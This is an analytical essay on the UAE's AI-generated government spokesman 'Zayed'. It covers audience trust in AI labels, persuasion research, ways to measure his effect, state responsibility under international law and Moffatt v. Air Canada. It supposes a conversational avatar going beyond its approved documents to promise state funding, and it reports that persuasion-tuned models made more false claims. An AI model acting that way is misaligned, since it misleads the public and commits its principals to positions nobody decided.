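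The badge itself probably did not distract people, because a similar badge denying the use of AI caused no such loss. Long and colleagues suggest that people pay less attention to a message once they know AI made it. The labels did not change how often people clicked for more information.

These were still images with captions. A speaking figure might hold people's attention better, or viewers might study his face and miss details such as the date of the expedition. Comparing Zayed with a plain captioned video would show which happens.

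### Whether people believe the message

In the same experiment, the AI label lowered the posts' credibility rating by 0.18 points on a seven-point scale. The average rating was 6.1, so people still found the labelled posts highly credible.

For *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message supporting a policy, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author. Support for the policy rose by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. It rose about one point less with the AI label than with the human label, a difference that could be due to chance. Given the margin of error, the AI label could still have a modest effect,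 reducing the gain by up to 2.9 points.

Older participants reacted about three points worse to the AI label than to the human one. If that holds elsewhere, Zayed could gain younger viewers but persuade older ones less, which would undercut the promise of engagement "across generations".

Gallegos and colleagues used text, but other experiments have used on-screen presenters. In *Artificial intelligence versus human news anchors*, Breviglieri, Guerreiro and Loureiro showed 152 people a video with an AI presenter and 154 people the same video with a human presenter. The two groups reported similar trust. An experiment of this size can reliably detect only a fairly large difference, of about a third of a standard deviation (the usual measure of how much answers vary) or more. The people who saw the AI presenter also read a description of personalised news, which may have affected their answers.

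*When news is “written by artificial intelligence”* (Licenji and Hoxha, 2026) reviewed 47 studies of AI in journalism. Most of the 28 that allowed a comparison of credibility found either no difference between AI and human authors or a difference that depended on the circumstances. Only 15 allowed a comparison of trust, and of those, several found less trust in AI and none found clearly more. The studies came from many places, and few examined cultural differences.

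According to the review, people tend to be more sceptical when a label implies full automation and does not mention human oversight. The office might therefore reduce scepticism by stating on each video that an official approved the text, if this is true. A smaller change of wording probably won't help, since Long and colleagues found no significant difference between "edited by AI" and "generated by AI".

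In *Can AI Become Walter Cronkite?* (2025), people trusted human journalists more than AI ones, although they thought the AI ones were less biased. Seeming less biased is unlikely to help Zayed much, because he is openly a government spokesman. Campaigns & Elections' *AI Disclaimers on Campaign Ads Are Sowing Mistrust, Study Finds* reports that AI disclaimers made viewers trust American political ads less, even when the ads contained nothing made by AI. A foundation of the political consultants' trade association conducted that research, and consultants have an interest in fewer disclaimers.

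In an experiment with 433 people, Lin and Zhang found that an AI label made correct science information less credible and false information more credible. This is a concern for an office that publicises polar science, because Zayed's AI caption could reduce trust in its accurate statements. It could also make false claims in a forged Zayed video more believable if the forger left it on.

Audiences are probably least likely to trust an AI speaker when it delivers bad news. People judged an organisation's statements about a fictitious crisis more credible when they believed a human had written them, according to PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence loses out to humans in credibility during corporate crisis responses*. Zayed could safely announce a research grant, but if a scientist died on a polar expedition, the office would do better to have a person announce it on camera.

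### What people think of the institution

An audience can believe a message and still think less of its source. Long and colleagues are inconsistent about whether an early label makes people think less of the source. They report in their results that disclosure lowered ratings of the CDC's trustworthiness by 0.18 points, but write in their discussion that early disclosure did not affect the source's credibility.

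Their result on late disclosure is clearer. One group saw the posts without a label, then read that, according to news reports, the CDC had used AI and chosen not to disclose it. They rated the CDC's trustworthiness 0.50 points lower than people who had seen a label from the start. Zayed's office announced openly that he is AI-generated, so it is in a much better position than the CDC in the study's scenario. A permanent caption would help preserve that advantage, since viewers who took him for a human official could feel deceived when they found out.

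Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, found greater harm to the organisation. They asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in the United Kingdom to name a political issue that mattered to them. Each person then read about a campaign that held a different view on that issue and wanted to either inform or persuade people, using either a human campaigner or an AI chatbot. The table shows how the chatbot's ratings differed from the human's on seven-point scales.

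| Rating | US | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Willingness to take part | +0.02 (not significant) | −0.03 (not significant) |
| Threat to one's freedom of opinion | +0.19 | +0.27 |
| Acceptability | −0.58 | −0.55 |
| Positive impact | −0.44 | −0.31 |
| Wish to avoid future campaign contact | +0.38 | +0.50 |
| Negative view of the organisation | +0.55 | +0.48 |

People were as willing to talk to the chatbot as to the human, but they thought worse of the organisation for using it, especially if they already saw AI as risky. An office that counted only conversations would therefore miss the damage to its reputation.

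In the UK, using a chatbot hurt the organisation more when the aim was to inform people than when it was to persuade them. The published estimates imply a penalty of about 0.63 points when the chatbot was used to inform and 0.33 when it was used to persuade. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch had expected the opposite. Campaigns that try to change people's minds already annoy them, so using a chatbot may do less further damage.

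The participants only read about the chatbot, so the experiment is a reasonable guide to how people react to news about Zayed but a weaker guide to how they react to watching him. The participants were also responding to a political opponent on an issue they cared about. Agricultural research is much less divisive, so the penalty for Zayed's office could well be smaller.

A state broadcaster's avatar speaking to foreigners would be a closer match to Zayed. *AI anchors as transmitters of public diplomacy*, presented at a conference in July 2025, proposed an experiment with such avatars. American viewers would watch AI anchors from Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, present environmental or political news, with or without an AI label. The conference abstract describes only the plan, but the International Affairs Office could copy the design.

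### Persuasion in conversation

Conversational AI can be very persuasive. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 participants, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Post-training, meaning further training of a finished model to make it more convincing, increased the models' persuasiveness by up to 51%, and instructions on how to argue increased it by up to 27%.

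Tailoring arguments to the individual and using larger models mattered less. The more effective methods worked by getting models to find relevant information quickly and use it strategically. But when Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 of the models' claims, they found these methods also made the models less accurate. Tuning an AI spokesman to be convincing could therefore lead it to make more false statements.

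Models have since become more persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compares AI with ordinary people, the best performers from a persuasion tournament, and elite debaters, including four world champions.

These results would matter for Zayed if he answered questions, but they have little bearing on a scripted video. If someone doubts that polar research is worth the money, a chatbot can respond with facts about the programme's benefits and then address the next objection. A video's script is written in advance for all viewers, so it can't adapt to each person's doubts. Scripts can still persuade, as the fixed messages in Gallegos and colleagues' experiment did, but not by responding to objections.

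Even a conversational Zayed might persuade less than the models in these experiments. The 2026 experiments used written conversations, and a speaking avatar takes longer to present the same number of facts. People also resist a chatbot that they think takes a side, as a government spokesman obviously does. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) reports an experiment in which the stronger of two treatments lowered people's ratings of a chatbot's persuasiveness by 0.31 standard deviations and their willingness to have another such conversation by 0.20.

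### Young people who already use AI

Young people's familiarity with AI is the best argument for the office's choice of an AI spokesman. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) describes a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Of these, 82% had used AI to look something up, 68% had asked it for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. Some 72% said they spent time online scrolling through short content, mostly on TikTok and Instagram. The office could reach some of them through its Instagram account.

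But asking a chatbot for advice is very different from listening to a government through one. A student who asks a chatbot about a job application picks the subject, expects help with their own problem, and can ask again if the answer isn't useful. If Zayed appears in the same student's feed with news of a research partnership, the office has picked the subject, and the student can simply scroll past. Allowing questions would give the student more control, but Zayed would still be useful only to people who wanted to know about the office's work.

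The 68% also includes anyone who has asked for advice, however rarely. In the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom, 20% of the young people surveyed used AI every day, compared with almost 40% in Brazil. Nearly half of those in the first three countries had used it no more than a few times in the past month. An office with an international audience cannot assume that young people everywhere are equally comfortable with AI.

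People also use sources they don't trust much. In Portugal, 24% of people trust news from chatbots and 21% trust news from social media, compared with 51% for news in general, according to the Portuguese news agency Lusa (2026). Social media is Zayed's main channel, so it may be as much of a handicap as his being artificial.

### Novelty against fading interest

An AI spokesman is still unusual enough to attract attention, and the office could produce more videos with him than an official has time to record. If that brings in more viewers, it could easily make up for the small loss in learning that Long and colleagues found. For example, if a human presenter reaches 10,000 people and 79% remember the main fact, that is 7,900 people. If only 76% of Zayed's viewers remember it, he needs about 10,400 viewers, or 4% more, to inform as many people.

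If people think slightly worse of an office for using an AI spokesman, a larger audience means more people who think worse of it, so audience size does not make up for a loss of trust in the same way. The office would have to decide whether informing more people justified that loss, and it would first need to know whether the loss occurs with an uncontroversial subject like polar science.

Novelty also wears off. Ukraine's foreign ministry dropped Victoria Shi within months because journalists were not interested, and much of the early attention to Jordan's Farah consisted of jokes. Most of the studies that Licenji and Hoxha reviewed showed people a single article, so they provide little evidence of how people respond to an AI presenter they have seen many times. People may get used to Zayed and stop minding that he is artificial, or they may get bored with him.

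Zayed will probably get more attention than an ordinary press release at first, but lose much of it unless the videos' content is worth watching. There is little evidence that people will disbelieve routine announcements from him, and even less that hearing them from an avatar will make people feel closer to the office.

### How the office could measure his effect

To find out whether Zayed helps, the office would need to compare him with a human presenter reading the same words. View counts alone are not enough, because a popular subject attracts viewers whoever presents it.

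The office could start with a survey experiment. Staff would make three videos from one approved script: one with Zayed and a clear AI label, one with a human official and one with only pictures and captions. The captioned version would show whether showing a face makes any difference. Researchers would randomly assign each participant to one video, then ask what it said, whether they believed it and how much they trusted the office. They would need to run the experiment in Arabic and English, inside and outside the UAE, with enough people under 25 to analyse that group separately.

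If ratings of the office varied as much as ratings of the CDC did, each group would need about 1,000 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.18 points. To detect the same difference among people under 25, the researchers would need about 1,000 people of that age in each group.

People in a survey have to watch the video they are shown, so the office would have to measure attention on Instagram itself. Over six months it could publish 40 short announcements and choose at random whether Zayed or a human official presents each one. For each presenter, it would compare how many people watched to the end, how many were under 25 and how many came back for later videos. If Zayed's lead over the human presenter was large in the first ten videos and gone by the last ten, novelty probably explained most of it.

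## Who is responsible for what an AI spokesman says

Viewers may react differently to Zayed and a human official reading the same approved text, but the office is responsible for the text either way. In *Forms of Talk*, the sociologist Erving Goffman (1981) distinguished three roles in speaking, which different people can fill. The animator produces the sounds, and the author chooses the sentiments and the words. The principal is the person or body whose position the words express and who "is committed to what the words say".

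In ordinary conversation one person usually fills all three roles. Goffman's exceptions include reading from a prepared script and interpreting a speech as the speaker gives it. If a politician gives a speech that a speechwriter wrote, the interpreter voices the words, the speechwriter composed them, and the politician stands behind them.

| Role | Human press officer | Scripted avatar | Conversational avatar |
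|---|---|---|---|
| Animator | The press officer | The avatar | The avatar |
| Author | The press officer or a colleague | Staff, perhaps using a model's draft | A language model, working from the office's documents and instructions |
| Principal | The office | The office | The office |

The office is the principal in every case. The launch statement leaves little doubt about this, since the Abu Dhabi Media Office's version calls Zayed "their AI spokesperson".

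The author is harder to identify when an AI spokesman is used in conversation. When the model keeps to the approved documents, it generates only the wording of a position that officials have chosen. If it goes beyond the documents, it generates the position too, and the office appears committed to something that nobody there decided.

Goffman also points out that people can change the capacity in which they speak, as committee members do when they "change hats". A press officer can tell a journalist that a remark is a personal opinion. Zayed has no personal opinions, so the office could hardly excuse one of his remarks as personal.

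According to Sidnell's *Reframing Footing*, the anthropologist Paul Kockelman has suggested extending Goffman's ideas from speech to all human action. International lawyers already treat an official statement as an act and have rules for deciding whose act it is.

### Whether his words count as the state's

In 2001 the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, adopted articles on when a state is responsible for wrongful acts. Under Article 4, the conduct of any state organ is an act of the state, whatever the organ's function or rank. The Commission cites a ruling by the UN's main court that this rule is customary law, so it applies whether or not a state has signed a treaty.

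The rule covers local authorities and junior officials acting in their official capacity, as well as foreign ministries. The Commission mentions government guidance to companies as an example of conduct that is clearly the state's. An office inside the Presidential Court is almost certainly a state organ, and Zayed's statements are that office's conduct, like the posts on its Instagram account. Zayed is not an organ himself, because the term covers people and institutions, and he is neither. The state would probably still be responsible if the office hired a company to run him, since Article 8 covers people who act on a state's instructions or under its direction or control.

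Under Article 7, the conduct of a state organ that exceeds its authority or disobeys instructions is still the state's if the organ was acting in an official capacity, even if other parts of the government disown it. In the Caire case, two Mexican officers tried to extort money from a French national, took him to their barracks and shot him. The claims commission held Mexico responsible because the officers had used their position to do it. Spain's government had justified such a rule in 1898 on the ground that outsiders usually have no practical way to prove whether an agent was following orders.

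If the office told Zayed's model to discuss only science and agriculture and it answered a question about sanctions, the office could not disown the answer by publishing those instructions. The Commission wrote Article 7 with people and public bodies in mind, so applying it to software is an inference. But officials would have decided to let the system answer the public in the office's name, and the office is plainly responsible for that decision.

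The Commission quotes a tribunal's requirement to identify the actors and their link to the state "with reasonable certainty". A foreign government that wanted to hold the UAE to a clip of Zayed would therefore first have to show that the clip came from the office and was not forged. A signed provenance record would make this easier.

A statement can also count as the state's without having legal consequences. If Zayed gives the wrong departure date for an expedition, the UAE has made a false statement but probably has not broken an international obligation. A promise is more serious because it may create a new obligation.

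### When a statement binds a state

The leading case on such promises is Nuclear Tests, which Australia brought against France over its atmospheric tests in the South Pacific. In 1974 the French president and his ministers announced several times that the tests would end. The International Court of Justice (1974) found that these statements bound France, and ruled by nine votes to six that Australia's claim no longer had any object.

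The court held that a declaration binds a state if the state makes it publicly and intends to be bound, even if no other state accepts it or replies. The declaration can be oral, and the French statements the court considered included remarks at press conferences and in a television interview. But not every announcement is a promise, and courts should give a narrow reading to any statement that would limit a state's freedom.

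Small differences in wording mattered. A French embassy note in June had said that the coming tests would be the last of their type "in the normal course of events". At a press conference in October, the defence minister said twice that there would be no atmospheric tests in 1975. When someone remarked that he had left out the qualification, he agreed. The court relied on this exchange and an earlier statement by the president to find that the promise was not subject to that condition. A language model that shortens an official text can easily drop a condition in the same way, but no minister would be there to confirm that the omission was intended.

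The International Law Commission's *Guiding Principles applicable to unilateral declarations of States* (2006) set out who can make declarations that bind a state. Heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers can do so because of their posts. In the UAE these are Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid and Sheikh Abdullah bin Zayed. Others can bind the state only in areas where it has authorised them to. Giving an avatar a minister's title, as Albania did with Diella, would not by itself give it that authority.

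The promise must also be clear and specific. If its scope is in doubt, the narrower reading applies, and the Commission advises particular caution when a declaration has no specific addressee.

### A promise of money in a live answer

Emirates 24/7 implied that Zayed can take questions, but the office has not confirmed this. Suppose he can, and an adviser at a foreign science ministry asks him about a planned polar research station. The office has agreed only to study the proposal, but Zayed replies, "The UAE will fund the station."

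If the answer is genuine, it is very probably a statement by the state, but almost certainly not a binding promise. This is mainly because nothing published suggests that anyone has given Zayed the power to commit the state to new projects. The ministry could point out that a polar station fits the office's work on international science projects very well, but running projects is different from having the power to commit the state to new ones.

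The UAE could also argue that no official intended to promise anything. That would help but might not be enough on its own, because courts infer a state's intention from the statement and its circumstances. The International Law Commission acknowledges that it is often hard to tell whether a state is bound by what it intended or by the expectations it raised. The circumstances here favour the UAE, because the answer gave no amount or date and a chat with an AI figure is an unlikely place for a government to commit money. The speaker would lack authority even if it made a clear and specific promise, such as "The UAE will pay $20 million to the station by March".

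The Commission's examples include a statement by Cuba's foreign minister about supplying vaccines to Uruguay, which Uruguay refused. An offer of aid can therefore raise these questions, but the foreign minister held one of the three posts whose holders can bind a state.

If Sheikh Abdullah repeated Zayed's promise at a press conference, however, his statement could bind the UAE, and Zayed's earlier answer might be used to interpret it. According to the Commission, a series of statements can create an obligation even if none of them would do so alone. It also notes that silence can sometimes bind a state if others reasonably rely on it, so the office should correct a wrong answer once it knows about it.

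A correction can stop people from relying on the statement, but it cannot undo the fact that the state made it. The office would need to tell the ministry directly, say which sentence was wrong and explain that it had agreed only to study the proposal. If the answer had spread online, the office would also need to publish the correction there. A named official should sign it, because a second message from Zayed would leave people wondering which one to believe.

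Staff would also have to search the conversation records for other people who received the same answer, because a model can repeat a mistake in hundreds of separate conversations before anyone at the office notices. When a press officer makes a mistake at a briefing, the office usually knows who was in the room.

If the promise were binding, the UAE could not withdraw it arbitrarily. Under the Guiding Principles, whether a withdrawal is arbitrary depends on any terms the promise set for withdrawal, how far others have relied on it and whether circumstances have fundamentally changed. A ministry that had already hired builders because of the promise would have a much stronger case against withdrawal than one that received a correction the next morning.

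### What Air Canada's chatbot case adds

A private person who loses money because of a chatbot's answer would normally have to rely on national law. A well-known example is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Air Canada's chatbot told Moffatt that passengers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer linked to a page where the airline said it did not accept such requests after travel.

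Moffatt bought two tickets for C$1,630.36 and applied for the refund within the 90 days. The airline admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but refused it. The airline argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, understood the airline to be claiming that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website. The fares should have cost C$979.48, so he awarded Moffatt the difference of C$650.88, plus interest and fees.

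The airline also argued that Moffatt could have found the right information on its website. Rivers replied that customers had no reason to trust one part of the site more than another. By the same reasoning, an office could not excuse a wrong answer from its avatar just by linking to the correct document.

The case applies less clearly to governments. Rivers found that Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care because Moffatt was a customer. Someone who asks Zayed about an expedition is not the office's customer. If a scientist bought a plane ticket because Zayed had wrongly told her she had a place, she would first have to show that the office owed her a duty of care. She might also have to overcome state immunity if she sued outside the UAE.

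The airline was liable because it had not taken reasonable care, so the decision doesn't make an institution liable for every mistake its chatbot makes. An office that had tested its system thoroughly might have a better defence.

The decision also carries limited weight. The tribunal works online and handles claims of up to C$5,000, according to the law firm AHBL's *Recent Aviation Decisions from the British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal*. The legal scholar Steve Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called it a "low-level decision" with a rather superficial analysis, though he expected many similar cases to follow. The lawyer Barry Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, saw it as a small step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools. The case may not have involved a language model, since Air Canada never explained how its chatbot worked.

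The ruling still helps rebut the excuse that a statement came from the machine and not the institution. The International Law Commission's rules lead to much the same result for states, through different reasoning.

### Whether an avatar shields officials from questions

Holding the office legally responsible does little for a journalist who wants an explanation today. An avatar might let officials speak in public without having to face questions. That objection rests on four premises:

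1. People who exercise public power should answer questions about how they use it, including unwelcome ones.
2. A human spokesperson provides some of this, because journalists can challenge an answer and ask for more.
3. An avatar cannot do the same.
4. Officials will use the avatar in place of answering questions themselves.

The first premise has less institutional support in the UAE than in an electoral democracy. Political parties are banned, and all executive, legislative and judicial authority ultimately rests with seven hereditary rulers, according to Freedom House's *United Arab Emirates* (2026). But the office says it wants "public engagement" through Zayed, and that engagement is worth little if it never includes awkward questions.

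The French defence minister's press conference supports the second premise, since a single remark from the audience made his promise clearer. The usual reply is that human spokespeople also read prepared lines, often ones they had no part in writing. That is true, so little is lost if Zayed presents a statement that the office would otherwise have issued on paper. More is lost if his video replaces a briefing, because journalists can question a human spokesperson after the prepared lines and report any refusal to answer, which they can't do with a scripted video.

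The third premise is clearly true of scripted avatars, but only partly true of conversational ones. A conversational avatar could answer more routine questions than a small press office has time for, and at any hour. But if a journalist asks why the office chose one partner over another and the documents don't explain it, the model can only decline or guess, while a press officer can ask the person who made the decision.

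The evidence for the fourth premise is weak. Jordan's government spokesman kept his job when Farah was introduced, and Kazakhstan's Jibek took questions during a break in an ordinary briefing. Zayed's office said only that he would "contribute" to its communications. These cases support the reply that officials can still be questioned, but not that they will answer. When Malaysia's PMX AI went offline, the prime minister's office did not answer journalists who asked about it.

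That reply also depends on journalists being free to ask, and to report that nobody answered. The UAE ranks 158th of 180 countries in the 2026 press freedom index from Reporters Without Borders, up from 164th in 2025, according to State Media Monitor. Its score also rose, from 26.91 to 30.86, so the higher rank was not only due to other countries falling. But it is still in the worst category, "very serious", and the organisation noted intensified repression in 2026. A year earlier, Reporters Without Borders had written that repressive legal systems, political pressure and threats against journalists hampered the press in the Gulf's richer countries.

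The UAE government presents control of information partly as a matter of security, as in the minister's remarks on wartime fake news, reported by Al Shouk. A country under attack has good reason to want a reliable official source and to act against forged announcements. Security is a much weaker reason for officials to avoid questions about a research grant. Strict rules on false information also make official confirmation more valuable, because journalists may be reluctant to publish without it. They could not get that confirmation if the only official source were a scripted avatar.

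Within the UAE, then, the fact that officials can still be questioned is not very reassuring. Zayed did not create that problem, and he has less questioning to displace where journalists already ask few hard questions. The ability to question officials is more reassuring abroad, where much of his audience lives. Foreign newspapers can report that a question went unanswered, and a university considering a joint project can insist on speaking to a person.

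The office could answer much of the objection by publishing with each video the name of the official who approved the text and an address for questions. This would take little effort, but it would help only if someone at that address replied, including to questions the office would prefer not to answer.
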